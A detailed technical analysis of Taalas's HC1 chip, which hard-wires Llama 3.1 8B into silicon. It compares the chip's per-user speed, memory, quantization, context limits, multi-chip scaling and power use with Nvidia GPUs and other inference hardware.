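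Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, would narrow the gap more. Spheron lists its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, which gives a limit of 1,375 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. If it reached 71% of its limit, as the B200 did, it would generate about 970 tokens per second, and the HC1 would be about 17 times as fast instead of 48. Nvidia has published no result for this model on Vera Rubin. In the September round of MLPerf, it entered Vera Rubin as a preview, the category for systems not yet generally available. On DeepSeek R1, with at least 67 tokens per second for each user, 72 Vera Rubin GPUs produced 2.5 times as many tokens as 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

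In November, Koparkar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on work by AI agents. Throughput per watt measures the efficiency of a whole system, not how fast one person's answer appears.

Nvidia's closest equivalent to the HC1 is the Groq 3 LPX, which came out of its licensing deal with Groq. It entered full production on 24 August, 18 days after AMD announced the purchase of Taalas (Wheatley, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, 2026). Its chips keep the weights in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself, instead of in HBM. Each chip can read about 150 terabytes per second, almost 20 times as much as a B200, but holds only 500 megabytes. A model therefore has to be spread over dozens of chips, and a rack holds up to 256 (Pixel Magazine,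 *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens*, 2026).

Artificial Analysis, the source of three of the bars on Taalas's chart, measured one of these racks at 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token prompt. Gemma 4 31B is a Google model with about four times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. Cerebras, the next fastest in that test, reached 882 tokens per second.

The bandwidth formula can't convert this result to the smaller model. At 8 bits per weight, Gemma 4 31B would need at least 62 of the chips, which together could read the weights about 300,000 times per second. The rack runs at around 1% of that speed, so something other than bandwidth limits it, most likely the passing of results from chip to chip.

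But the Groq 3 LPX would almost certainly exceed 3,400 tokens per second on a model a quarter of the size, with a prompt a hundredth as long. The HC1's lead over the LPX on Llama 3.1 8B is therefore probably less than fivefold (16,960 ÷ 3,400 = 5.0), although this compares a single chip with a rack. Nvidia offers the LPX to work alongside its GPUs, not replace them. 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026) describes a plan in which Rubin GPUs process the long prompts and the Groq chips write the answers quickly for individual users.

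## How the Taalas chip writes a token

At 16,960 tokens per second, the HC1 writes a token in about 59 microseconds. In that time, a B200 could read less than 3% of Llama 3.1 8B's 16-bit weights from its memory. The HC1 doesn't have to fetch its weights, because they sit next to the circuits that use them. Taalas has described this design in outline but keeps the central circuit secret. It also hasn't said how many people can use one chip at once.

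### The path of a token

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 8.03 billion weights, according to *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), a paper on automated chip design. The model first uses a table to convert the current token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then changes the list in two steps. The attention step compares the token with earlier ones, using the keys and values in the KV cache, and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The feed-forward step works on the token alone. Both steps multiply the list by large tables of weights. After the last layer, one more table turns the list into a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. The system picks one and repeats the process with it.

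A GPU uses the same arithmetic circuits for all 32 layers and loads each layer's weights as needed. On the HC1, every layer's weights have a fixed place on the chip. *How Taalas "prints" LLM onto a chip?* (2026), a blog post by a software developer, describes the 32 layers as arranged one after another, with wires carrying results from one layer's transistors to the next. This description is plausible, but it is not Taalas's own. The developer pieced it together from articles and forum discussions.

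*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) gives a more technical account. Pai, an independent researcher, wrote an open-source tool for designing chips with built-in weights and compared the approach with a Taalas patent filing. According to Pai, the HC1 reads its weights once per token, over a very short distance. Separate digital circuits that hold no weights calculate the attention scores, and rewritable memory on the same chip holds the KV cache. The filing covers only the memory for the weights, so part of Pai's description is also an inference. But any chip that runs Llama without outside memory needs a similar division between weights and cache, because the cache changes with every token.

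### Permanent and rewritable memory

The HC1 keeps the weights in mask ROM, a kind of read-only memory. Factories make chips by projecting light through patterned masks onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. In a mask ROM, the pattern on a mask determines the data, so nobody can change the data after manufacture, as *Two dies in one package* (2021) explains. MSOE's *ROM*, a set of engineering course slides, describes a version in which every memory cell has a transistor. The chip reads a 1 or a 0 depending on whether a via, a tiny vertical connection between two layers of the chip, links that transistor to an output line.

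The HC1 stores data that changes in SRAM, the usual fast memory inside processors. SRAM is too bulky for the weights because it normally takes six transistors per bit. Even at 3 bits per weight, the smaller of the two sizes Taalas uses, Llama's weights would need about 145 billion SRAM transistors, while the whole HC1 has 53 billion transistors.

The SRAM holds the KV cache and any LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model without touching its original weights. It adds a small correction to the result of each large multiplication:

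output = W × input + B × (A × input)

W is the permanent table of weights, and A and B are two thin tables in SRAM. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A could then have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B 4,096 rows and 16 columns, for a total of about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The chip's owner can load new adapters at any time to change the model's style or teach it a narrow task, but can't turn it into a different model.

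Trea, a patent database, lists a 2025 Taalas application for an architecture with a "model core and fine-tuning portion", which fits this arrangement. *ROMA* (2025), an academic paper, describes a similar chip for Llama 3 8B, with 1.86 gigabytes of ROM for the original weights, rounded to 2 bits each, and 304 megabytes of SRAM.

Taalas's announcement and product page don't say how much SRAM the HC1 has, but the chip's transistor count limits the amount. If each weight takes one transistor, as the founders claim, about 45 billion transistors are left for everything else. Using all of them for SRAM would provide at most 0.94 gigabytes and leave none for arithmetic.

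The public service accepts at most 6,144 tokens of text, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a paper from Exstill, which is designing a competing chip. A cache for that many tokens takes 0.8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which would use about 39 billion of the chip's 45 billion transistors. If the service keeps the whole cache on one chip, Taalas probably stores it with fewer bits per number.

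### The claim of one transistor per weight

Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do the multiplication that goes with it. He called the method "fully digital", meaning that, unlike some experimental AI chips, it doesn't rely on measuring intermediate voltages or currents. He called it a clever trick that Taalas doesn't want to broadcast, and declined to explain it further.

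Taken literally, the claim is surprising, because a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit number normally needs more than 200 transistors. That figure comes from *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), a paper about another way to build models into chips. At 200 transistors each, the multipliers for Llama 3.1 8B would need 1.6 trillion transistors, 30 times as many as the HC1 has.

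But the HC1 does run the model, and it has only 53 billion transistors, or 6.6 per weight, including the SRAM and all the control circuits. Taalas must therefore have found something far more compact than a separate multiplier for each weight, whether or not it uses exactly one transistor per weight.

Storing several bits with one transistor is the easier part. If the factory can connect a transistor to any one of 16 lines, the choice of line records 4 bits, because 4 bits have 16 possible values. Intel did something comparable decades ago in the ROM of its 8087 math chip, which *Two bits per transistor* (2018) describes.

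The multiplication is harder to explain, but many weights may share a few multipliers. Suppose the input is 3 and each weight is a whole number from 0 to 15. Sixteen small circuits can calculate all the possible products, from 0 to 45, and put each on its own wire. A weight of 7 then needs only a transistor that connects to the wire carrying 21. This would save a lot of circuitry because the model multiplies each input by thousands of weights, and all of them can use the same 16 products.

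Trea's list includes another Taalas patent application whose title, which begins "Large parameter set computation accelerator using memory with parameter encoding", would fit such a method. According to online discussion of the chip, the application's abstract describes multipliers that produce a set of results and a circuit that selects the right one for each stored value. If the HC1 works this way, Bajic's statement is true of the transistors that belong to each weight but leaves out the shared multipliers.

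*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* describes a chip that uses the same idea in reverse. The chip groups the inputs that share a weight value, adds up each group, and multiplies each sum by that value once. A unit with 2,880 inputs therefore needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

Pai's reading of the patent filing on the ROM suggests a different method. The filing describes cells with one transistor each. A via connects each transistor to a line chosen during manufacturing. To read a cell, the chip switches on its transistor, and a sense amplifier at the end of the line detects the change in voltage and outputs a 0 or 1. Pai says Taalas then multiplies in ordinary logic circuits. If so, the transistor stores the weight but doesn't take part in the multiplication, which is hard to reconcile with what Bajic said.

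The filing's description stops at the output of the sense amplifier, so it doesn't show how the multiplication works. The HC1 may also differ from the patents. Bajic spoke of 4 bits, for example, while his launch announcement lists a 3-bit base format for the HC1 and 4-bit numbers only for the second generation. The Next Platform counted 14 patent filings under Bajic's name, and some of them may eventually explain more. The transistor count makes the density believable, but outsiders can't yet check the multiplication method.

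### 59 microseconds

The speed on Taalas's chart leaves very little time for each step:

1 second ÷ 16,960 = 59 microseconds per token

59 microseconds ÷ 32 = 1.8 microseconds per layer

The true figure per layer is slightly lower, because the chip also needs time to score the possible next tokens and pick one.

A chip that fetched 16-bit weights from memory for every token would have to read about 16 gigabytes 16,960 times per second. That requires roughly 270 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 34 times the B200's. The HC1's weights have fewer bits, so the requirement would be 51 terabytes per second at 3 bits per weight, or 102 at 6 bits. Even the lower figure is more than six times the B200's HBM bandwidth.

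The HC1 performs about 270 trillion operations per second for one user, little more than a quarter of what an H200 can do at 16 bits. It is faster for a single user because its circuits don't have to wait for weights, not because it can do more arithmetic.

GPUs also lose time starting each step of the calculation. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured this on a B300 with Qwen3-1.7B, a model about a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. With one user, the GPU took 2.15 milliseconds per token, of which about 1.7 milliseconds were not spent reading memory. They used standard software and estimate that a hand-tuned version would be about twice as fast. But even half of 1.7 milliseconds is 14 times as long as the HC1 takes to write a whole token, so faster memory alone would not let a GPU match the HC1 on a model this small. The HC1 runs a single model, so its designers could fix the order of the steps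 in advance.

### Why the chip holds about 8 billion weights

Every weight on the HC1 takes up area on the chip itself, whereas a GPU's owner can store a larger model by using more HBM. The HC1 can hardly get bigger, because its 815 square millimetres are already close to the reticle limit of about 860, the largest area a chipmaking machine can expose through one mask.

Dividing the HC1's area by the number of weights gives about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, including the SRAM and everything else on the chip. Pai estimates that a ROM cell takes up about 0.07 square micrometres, with a range of 0.05 to 0.10, in a 7-nanometre process, which is close to the HC1's 6-nanometre one. That estimate is for weights with only three possible values. At 0.07 square micrometres per cell, one cell for each of Llama's 8 billion weights would cover 69% of the HC1. A chip of the same size filled with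 cells could hold 11.6 billion weights, but it would have no room for a cache or arithmetic circuits.

With ordinary multipliers, the chip would hold far fewer weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* gives a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre for a more advanced 5-nanometre process. At that density and 200 transistors per weight, a chip as large as the HC1 would hold about 560 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B would need 15 such chips. The model fits on one chip only because Taalas's cell is so compact. Larger models still need several chips or a denser generation.

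### Making a chip for another model

The two layers that Taalas changes for a new model are metal wiring above the transistors. The transistors are the same on every HC1, and the wiring sets the weights by determining which connections exist. ServeTheHome reports that these layers also set the dimensions of the model's tables, so the next model doesn't need exactly the same shape as Llama. But it must fit the chip's fixed number of transistors and amount of SRAM.

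Chip companies sold products based on this principle, called structured ASICs, in the early 2000s. They made one common base chip and customised only the wiring on top. Taalas extends this approach by using the wiring to store billions of weights.

Pai's project gives some independent support for the method. Pai put two sets of weights through the same design process, and the resulting designs differed only in the mask pattern. Both designs passed the open-source tools' checks for errors in layout, wiring and timing. Pai also converted a complete model with 2 billion weights into mask patterns. But Pai's test chip uses a much older 130-nanometre process, holds only a tiny fraction of a model, and won't come back from the factory until 2027.

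Taalas says it needs two months for a new model. Bajic counts from the day the company receives the model, and The Next Platform describes the end point as finished cards running it. TSMC could process wafers up to the layers that change before anyone has chosen a model, which would save a good part of the usual production time. It is not clear whether the two months include time for a failed first attempt. An error in the weights would require remaking the chip, while a GPU's owner could load a corrected file.

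### How many users can share an HC1

Taalas doesn't say how many users an HC1 can serve at full speed. Manohararajah and Thangarasa also looked for the number and concluded that Taalas hasn't published it. The chip's total throughput is therefore unknown, but it is at least the 16,960 tokens per second that one user gets, and it may be several times higher.

With a single user, layer 2 has to wait for layer 1, and the next token can't enter layer 1 until the current one has left layer 32. If each layer has its own circuits, 31 of the 32 layers are idle at any moment. Other users' tokens could move through the idle layers, as on an assembly line, without slowing anyone down. With 32 users, each with a token at a different layer, the HC1 would produce about 543,000 tokens per second in total.

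However, Taalas hasn't said that requests overlap in this way inside an HC1. If the layers share multipliers or attention circuits, less hardware sits idle for other requests to use. The Next Platform reports that Taalas plans to run larger models as an assembly line across several cards, but that doesn't show what happens within one card. The HC1's speed without batching also doesn't show whether it can batch requests.

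Memory probably limits the number of users to well below 32, because all their KV caches have to fit in at most 0.94 gigabytes of SRAM. The next table shows how many users would fit if each had a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, as on Taalas's chart, and if overlapping requests didn't slow each other down.

| Bits per number in the cache | Tokens that fit | Users | Total throughput, tokens per second |
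|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7,200 | 3 | 51,000 |
| 8 | 14,300 | 7 | 119,000 |
| 4 | 28,600 | 14 | 237,000 |

These are upper limits because they leave no transistors for anything except weights and SRAM. In Nvidia's test with the same text lengths, one B200 produced 31,948 tokens per second in total. An HC1 could therefore have from about half to seven times the total throughput of a B200, which is far below the 48-fold difference in speed per user.

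Exstill's design suggests that a chip with all its memory on board could serve several users at high speed. Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate 19,921 tokens per second for each of twelve users, or about 239,000 in total. Their figures come from circuit simulations of a chip that doesn't exist yet. The chip would run a model with 1.7 billion weights, and they designed the two together so that more conversations would fit.

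Overlap would also matter to someone who has the HC1 to themselves, because it affects prefill. With overlap, the chip could start on each token of the prompt before the previous one had passed through all the layers, and a 1,000-token prompt would take about 2 milliseconds. If the chip can only handle one token at a time, the prompt takes 59 milliseconds, as long as writing a 1,000-token answer. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a program that sends the chip hundreds of requests in a row could finish almost twice as fast with overlap. Taalas's announcement and product page give no prefill time.

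## Precision, text length and larger models

The GPUs on Taalas's chart probably store every weight of Llama 3.1 8B in 16 bits, while the HC1 stores some weights in 3 bits and the rest in 6, which makes its answers worse. The test also used short texts and a small model. A buyer who needs better answers, or needs to process longer documents or run a larger model, can't assume that the 48-fold lead would hold.

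### Rounding the weights to 3 and 6 bits

A 3-bit weight can take only 8 different values, compared with 16 at 4 bits, 64 at 6 bits and more than 65,000 at 16 bits. Suppose the original weights lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced. At 3 bits the values are 0.29 apart, so rounding can shift a weight by up to 0.14. The largest shift is about 0.07 at 4 bits and 0.016 at 6 bits, roughly halving with each extra bit.

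Some of these errors cancel out because the model adds up thousands of products for every result, but others build up over the 32 layers. Designers can also reduce the errors by putting more of the permitted values near zero, where most of a language model's weights are, instead of spacing them evenly.

XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* describes one way to do this, called a codebook. The ROM stores each weight as a position in a short table of permitted values, and the table sits in rewritable memory. If the HC1 works this way, its owner could load better values after manufacture and perhaps recover some quality. But all the weights that share a table entry would change together, and a 3-bit table has only eight entries. XPU.pub suggests that one chip could run several successive releases of a model, which seems optimistic with so few values per table.

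Bajic says Taalas used a 3-bit format because there was no standard for such small numbers when it began the design. The Kaitchup, whose author worked on evaluation and quantization for Taalas, calls the rounding very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and writes that it "clearly impacts model quality". The author praises the chip in the same article and had little reason to exaggerate the damage. Neither source gives a benchmark score for the HC1's answers, so the size of the loss is unknown.

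Taalas hasn't published the ratio of 3-bit to 6-bit weights either. The average would be 3.3 bits per weight if a tenth of the weights have 6 bits, and 4 bits if a third do. The HC1's model could therefore take up as much space as an ordinary 4-bit version, or a good deal less.

Tests of the same model on GPUs give only a rough guide. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models at 8 and 4 bits. Rounding to 8-bit floating-point numbers caused essentially no loss of accuracy. Well-tuned 8-bit whole numbers reduced accuracy by 1% to 3%, and 4-bit weights did about as well. Red Hat's *We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs* (2024), which appears to summarize the same tests, also reports that the quantized models fully recovered the original accuracy across academic and practical tasks.

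Those results don't extend to 3 bits. Quality tends to fall faster below 4 bits, because each bit removed doubles a rounding error that is no longer small. The 4-bit tests also rounded only the weights and kept the intermediate results at 16 bits. The Kaitchup describes the HC1's quantization as "full", which may mean that Taalas rounded the intermediate results too.

On this evidence, a GPU with good 4-bit weights would probably produce answers at least as good as the HC1's. It would also be faster than the GPUs on the chart, which would cut the HC1's lead over a B200 from 48-fold to an estimated 12- to 23-fold. Taalas could settle the quality question by running this model's MLPerf test, which sets a minimum quality score.

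A fast chip can make up for some lost quality. The Kaitchup suggests writing several answers and choosing the best. The HC1 could write 48 answers in the time the B200 on Taalas's chart writes one. This method works well where a program can check the answers, for example by running code. It works less well for questions of fact, because a model that has a fact wrong may give the same wrong answer 48 times.

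Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, inferred from the planned move to 4 bits that Taalas must need a long lead time for new models. This is compatible with the company's claim of two months per model, which covers putting a new model on an existing chip design. The number format is part of the design, and Taalas needs a new chip generation to change it.

### Longer texts

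Taalas's test covered about three pages of text in all, but Llama 3.1 8B can handle up to 131,072 tokens, usually written as 128k. At that length the KV cache is larger than the weights.

In each layer, the attention step makes 32 comparisons side by side, called heads. Groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, so the cache needs 8 sets per layer instead of 32. Each key and each value consists of 128 numbers:

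2 (key and value) × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 32 layers = 65,536 numbers per token

65,536 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

Those are 16-bit numbers. Quantization can shrink the cache too, at some further risk to quality.

| Text | Tokens | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas's test, at the end of the answer | 2,000 | 0.26 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Limit of Taalas's public service | 6,144 | 0.81 GB | 0.20 GB |
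| A dense 30-page contract | about 25,000 | 3.3 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B's maximum | 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 4.3 GB |

The public service limits the prompt and answer together to about nine pages of English, less than 5% of what the model can handle. That is enough for a chat or a news article but not for the contract.

Bajic calls the size of the context window (the longest text the model can take in) "configurable", so 6,144 tokens may be a setting and not the chip's maximum. But the HC1 can't come close to the full 131,072 tokens on its own. Its transistor count leaves room for at most 0.94 gigabytes of SRAM, so Taalas would have to store each number of the cache in less than one bit. Even the contract would fit only at about 4 bits per number, and only if the chip had almost no transistors left for arithmetic. Longer texts would need memory outside the chip, which Taalas designed the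 HC1 to avoid.

Longer texts also require more arithmetic per token, because the attention step compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, each earlier token adds about half a million operations to the 16 billion for the weights. Halfway through the answer in Taalas's test, attention adds 5% to the arithmetic for the weights. At 6,144 tokens it adds 20%, and at the model's full context length it takes more than four times as much arithmetic as the weights do.

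The chip also has to read the cache for every token. To generate 16,960 tokens per second with 6,144 tokens in a 16-bit cache, the HC1 would have to read about 14 terabytes per second from its SRAM. On-chip memory can be that fast, but Taalas has published a speed for only one text length, so there is no way to tell how much the HC1 slows down as the text gets longer.

A B200's speed is easier to estimate. On Taalas's chart, it takes 2.83 milliseconds per token. Reading a 6,144-token cache adds only 0.1 milliseconds. Reading a full-length cache adds 2.15 milliseconds, slowing the B200 to about 200 tokens per second, but the HC1 can't handle a cache that long.

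The length of the prompt can change the comparison even within the HC1's limit. The speeds on the chart leave out prefill, the stage in which the chip processes the prompt. An H200 needs at best 16 microseconds per token for this, while the HC1 needs 59 if it handles one token at a time, or about 2 if it works like an assembly line. The next table compares the total time for prompt and answer, assuming that neither chip slows down as the text grows.

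| Prompt and answer, in tokens | H200 | HC1, one token at a time | HC1, assembly line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 4.4 s | 0.12 s (37 times faster) | 0.06 s (72 times faster) |
| 5,000 and 1,000 | 4.4 s | 0.35 s (13 times faster) | 0.07 s (65 times faster) |
| 5,000 and 100 | 0.5 s | 0.30 s (1.7 times faster) | 0.015 s (34 times faster) |

The last row is typical of a program that reads several pages and returns a short summary or a label. For that kind of work, the HC1 could be anywhere from less than 2 times to more than 30 times as fast as the H200, depending on a design detail that Taalas hasn't disclosed.

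### Trials of the public chatbot

Anyone can try the HC1 through ChatJimmy, a free chatbot that Taalas put online when it launched the chip. ChatJimmy shows a speed next to each answer, and three news sites reported the speeds they saw.

| Tester | Request | Displayed speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CNX Software | ordinary questions | about 15,000 to 16,000 |
| CNX Software | a 100-page book | 15,651 |
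| ITdaily | an explanation in about 300 words | 15,735 |
| heise online | not given | almost 16,000 |

The readings are consistent with each other and 6% to 12% below the chart's 16,960 tokens per second. At 15,700 tokens per second, the speed multiples would be about 44 for the B200 and 68 for the H200. Part of the shortfall may come from how the service measures time. The chatbot answered the request for a book with a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds, which is about 1,000 tokens at the displayed speed. The HC1 could write them in 0.059 seconds at the chart's speed, so 5 milliseconds for reading the prompt and other overhead would explain the difference.

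However, Taalas's own service counts and times the tokens, and the reporters copied the speeds it displayed, so these are not independent measurements. In ITdaily's example, the answer had 256 words and took 0.031 seconds. At the displayed speed, that makes about 490 tokens, or 1.9 per word, while English text normally has about 1.3 or 1.4. The answer may have been in another language or contained a lot of formatting, both of which take more tokens, but the service may also have counted the tokens of the prompt. If only about 350 tokens belonged to the answer, the HC1 wrote it at roughly 11,000 tokens per second.

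CNX Software also saw a reading of nearly 20,000 when it asked for the sum of 2 and 2. An answer that short takes a fraction of a millisecond, so small timing errors change the reading a lot, and it is a poor measure of the chip's normal speed.

Users can still confirm part of the claim by timing the chatbot's response. A B200 at 353 tokens per second would need 2.8 seconds to write the book outline, slow enough for a user to see the text arriving. All three testers found the chatbot strikingly fast, and Willison did not post a video because it would have looked like a screenshot. If 1,000 tokens appear within a quarter of a second, including network delay, the service is writing at least 4,000 tokens per second, regardless of the speed it displays. That is more than 11 times the B200's speed on the chart.

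To check the full figure, a tester would need to exclude the internet delay, which can easily be longer than the time taken to generate the answer. One way is to time a short and a long answer on the tester's own computer and divide the difference in tokens by the difference in time. A 5,000-token answer should take 0.24 seconds longer than a 1,000-token answer on the HC1, and 11 seconds longer on a B200. Taalas offers access for developers' programs, so such a test is possible.

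Even a careful test of this kind wouldn't show how many chips run the service, how many people each one can serve at full speed or how much electricity they use. A few chat questions also don't measure how much quantization worsens the answers. CNX Software noticed wrong answers, but Llama 3.1 8B makes mistakes at full precision too. In August 2026, half a year after the launch, ServeTheHome was still relying on Taalas's own speed figures.

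### DeepSeek R1 and models on many chips

Taalas has also compared its technology with the B200 on DeepSeek R1, a much larger model with 671 billion weights. It puts its own speed at about 12,000 tokens per second per user. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reported that Taalas had already reached this speed with 30 chips, but The Kaitchup labels the figure a simulation.

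The number of chips shows that the second description is right. An HC1 holds about 8 billion weights, so DeepSeek R1 would need 84 of them. With 30 chips, each would have to hold 22 billion, close to the 20 billion that Paresh Kharya, Taalas's head of products, told The Next Platform to expect from the next-generation HC2. The Next Platform's own guess of around 35 cards also fits the HC2. Taalas hadn't made any HC2 chips in February 2026, so it couldn't have measured their performance.

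| Model | Weights, in billions | HC1 chips | HC2 chips, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 9 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 51 | 21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 84 | 34 |
| A model with a trillion weights | 1,000 | 125 | 50 |

Kharya also said that a few tens of chips would be enough even for "trillions of parameters". At 20 billion weights per chip, that is true for one trillion parameters, which would need 50 chips, but not for several trillion.

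DeepSeek R1 also needs more than one GPU. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than three times a B200's memory. But it is a mixture of experts, a model made of many specialized parts that uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs only about 37 billion of its weights per token. Eight B200s could read those 37 gigabytes at most 1,730 times per second if they divided the work perfectly, and real systems are much slower. SemiAnalysis reports over 700 tokens per second for a single user of DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip, without speculative decoding. Taalas's simulated speed is about 17 times that.

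Mixture-of-experts models don't suit Taalas's method as well as Llama 3.1 8B does. A GPU saves time on every token by skipping the experts it doesn't need, but Taalas has to build all of them into silicon. DeepSeek R1 uses only about 6% of its weights for each token. That is less than five times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B uses, but R1 needs 84 times as many HC1 chips. The idle parts of the chips could work for other users, if the chips can handle several requests at once.

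Connecting the chips requires little bandwidth. Taalas plans to give each card a group of consecutive layers, so that a token passes through the cards one after another. The weights stay on their cards, and only a list of intermediate numbers moves to the next one. For Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. At 16,960 tokens per second, that is 140 megabytes per second, a tiny part of what the PCI Express slots in an ordinary server can carry. The Next Platform also describes those slots as sufficient, whereas GPUs that split each layer between them need much faster links.

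But each transfer takes time, and a single user has to wait for all of them. At 12,000 tokens per second, a token takes 83 microseconds. If each of 30 transfers took 1 microsecond, 53 microseconds would remain for the calculations, or about 0.9 for each of DeepSeek R1's 61 layers. The HC1 takes 1.8 microseconds per layer for Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are smaller. The HC2 would therefore have to be more than twice as fast per layer, unless the simulation assumes speculative decoding. Bajic promises "even faster execution" for the HC2 but gives no number.

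ServeTheHome raised a different problem in August. The GPUs in a rack are all alike, but each Taalas chip holds a different part of the model. A company that needs ten chips for a model has to manufacture, package and test ten different products, and a fault in one delays the use of the other nine.

Taalas says the chip designs share all but two of their roughly 100 layers, so the 34 chips for DeepSeek R1 would need about 170 masks instead of some 3,400.

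This saves a lot of money but doesn't remove the risk of delay. Suppose each of the 34 designs has a 98% chance of working the first time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is then about 50% (0.98^34), compared with 82% for ten chips. The true odds may be better, because the designs share the same transistors and automated process, so Taalas could fix most faults once for all of them. Operators would also need spares of all 34 Taalas chips, whereas they can replace a broken GPU with any other of the same type.

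### The second model and the HC2

In February, Bajic announced that a mid-sized reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) would reach Taalas's labs in spring, still on the HC1 design, and be added to the company's public service soon after. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, would follow on the HC2 in winter.

ITdaily expected the second model to be slightly larger than the first, while The Next Platform wrote of a Llama 3.1 model with 20 billion weights on a single chip by summer. But Meta published Llama 3.1 only in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and 20 billion would not fit on one HC1. The reporter may have confused the second model with the planned capacity of the HC2. A mid-sized model on the HC1 design would most likely have needed several chips, and would have been the first real test of splitting a model between them.

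There is no public sign that this model has arrived. When AMD announced the purchase in August, ServeTheHome still described the HC1 with Llama 3.1 8B as Taalas's current hardware and said it was unclear how soon the demonstrator would lead to products for sale. XPU.pub mentioned no other model either. 박's report on the completed purchase in November covers AMD's plans for the technology but not the second model or the HC2. Taalas may have finished the model without announcing it, or dropped it when the sale to AMD came up.

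The HC2 wasn't late as of early December 2026, since winter had only just begun. It is more ambitious than the HC1. To fit 20 billion weights in the same area, Taalas has to cut the total chip area per weight from 0.10 to 0.04 square micrometres. It also plans to use 4 bits per weight. A more advanced manufacturing process would help, but Taalas hasn't named one.

The change to standard 4-bit floating-point numbers should also make comparisons fairer. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can calculate with such numbers directly, so a tester could run identical weights on an HC2 and a B200 without either chip gaining speed from coarser rounding. Such a test now depends on AMD, which has given no date for the HC2.

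## Power and cost

In his launch announcement, Bajic claimed that the HC1 costs 20 times less to build and uses 10 times less power, but he did not say less than what. Reporters assumed different baselines. SiliconANGLE took the power claim to mean that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of an H200. CNX Software applied both claims to Cerebras's chip, and Notebookcheck also used Cerebras as the baseline. ITdaily wrote that the chip costs 20 times less to produce than "traditional AI accelerators", and heise online took both claims as comparisons with GPU inference in general.

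The wording slightly favours Cerebras as the point of comparison, because Bajic pairs both claims with the "nearly 10X" gain in speed. But earlier in the announcement he calls Taalas's chips an order of magnitude faster, cheaper and lower in power than models that run as software, which would include those on any GPU.

### Power per card and per server

Bajic told The Next Platform that an HC1 card uses about 200 watts and that a server with ten cards runs at 2,500 watts. The server's two processors, fans and other parts therefore account for about 500 watts, or 50 per card. The Kaitchup gives around 250 watts per card, which is probably the server's total divided by ten. Taalas lists only the server's power on its product page. In August, Futurum noted that the 200-watt figure came from the company and still needed independent validation.

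Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at about 1,000. Its eight-GPU servers draw up to about 10,200 watts with H200s and 14,300 with B200s. heise online puts Cerebras's wafer-sized chip at 15,000 watts.

| Comparison system | Its power | HC1 hardware | HC1 hardware uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 700 W | one card, 200 W | 3.5 times less |
| One B200 | 1,000 W | one card, 200 W | 5 times less |
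| Server with eight H200s | 10,200 W | ten-card server, 2,500 W | 4.1 times less |
| Server with eight B200s | 14,300 W | ten-card server, 2,500 W | 5.7 times less |
| Cerebras chip | 15,000 W | ten-card server, 2,500 W | 6 times less |
| Cerebras chip | 15,000 W | one card, 200 W | 75 times less |

No row in the table gives a factor of 10. SiliconANGLE's version is the easiest to reject, because a tenth of an H200's 700 watts is 70 watts, about a third of what Bajic says the Taalas card uses. The factor of 10 may be a rough order of magnitude, or Taalas may have compared systems of equal output.

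Other chip companies' power claims have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* reports that Positron's 2,000-watt system beats the H200 while using 33% as much power. A single H200 uses far less than 2,000 watts, so the comparison must be with a system that uses about 6,000 watts, roughly the combined rating of eight H200s.

### Energy per token

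Power alone says little about efficiency, because a chip that draws half as much but takes three times as long uses more energy. One watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's power by its total tokens per second gives the energy per token. For a single user, the speeds on Taalas's chart give:

HC1 card: 200 W ÷ 16,960 = 12 millijoules

HC1 card with its share of the server: 250 W ÷ 16,960 = 15 millijoules

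H200: 700 W ÷ 230 = 3.0 joules

B200: 1,000 W ÷ 353 = 2.8 joules

The H200 uses about 260 times as much energy per token as the HC1 card, and the B200 about 240 times as much. These ratios are larger than the headline speed ratios of 74 and 48 because the HC1 also draws less power. The H200 draws 3.5 times as much power as the HC1, and 74 × 3.5 = 259.

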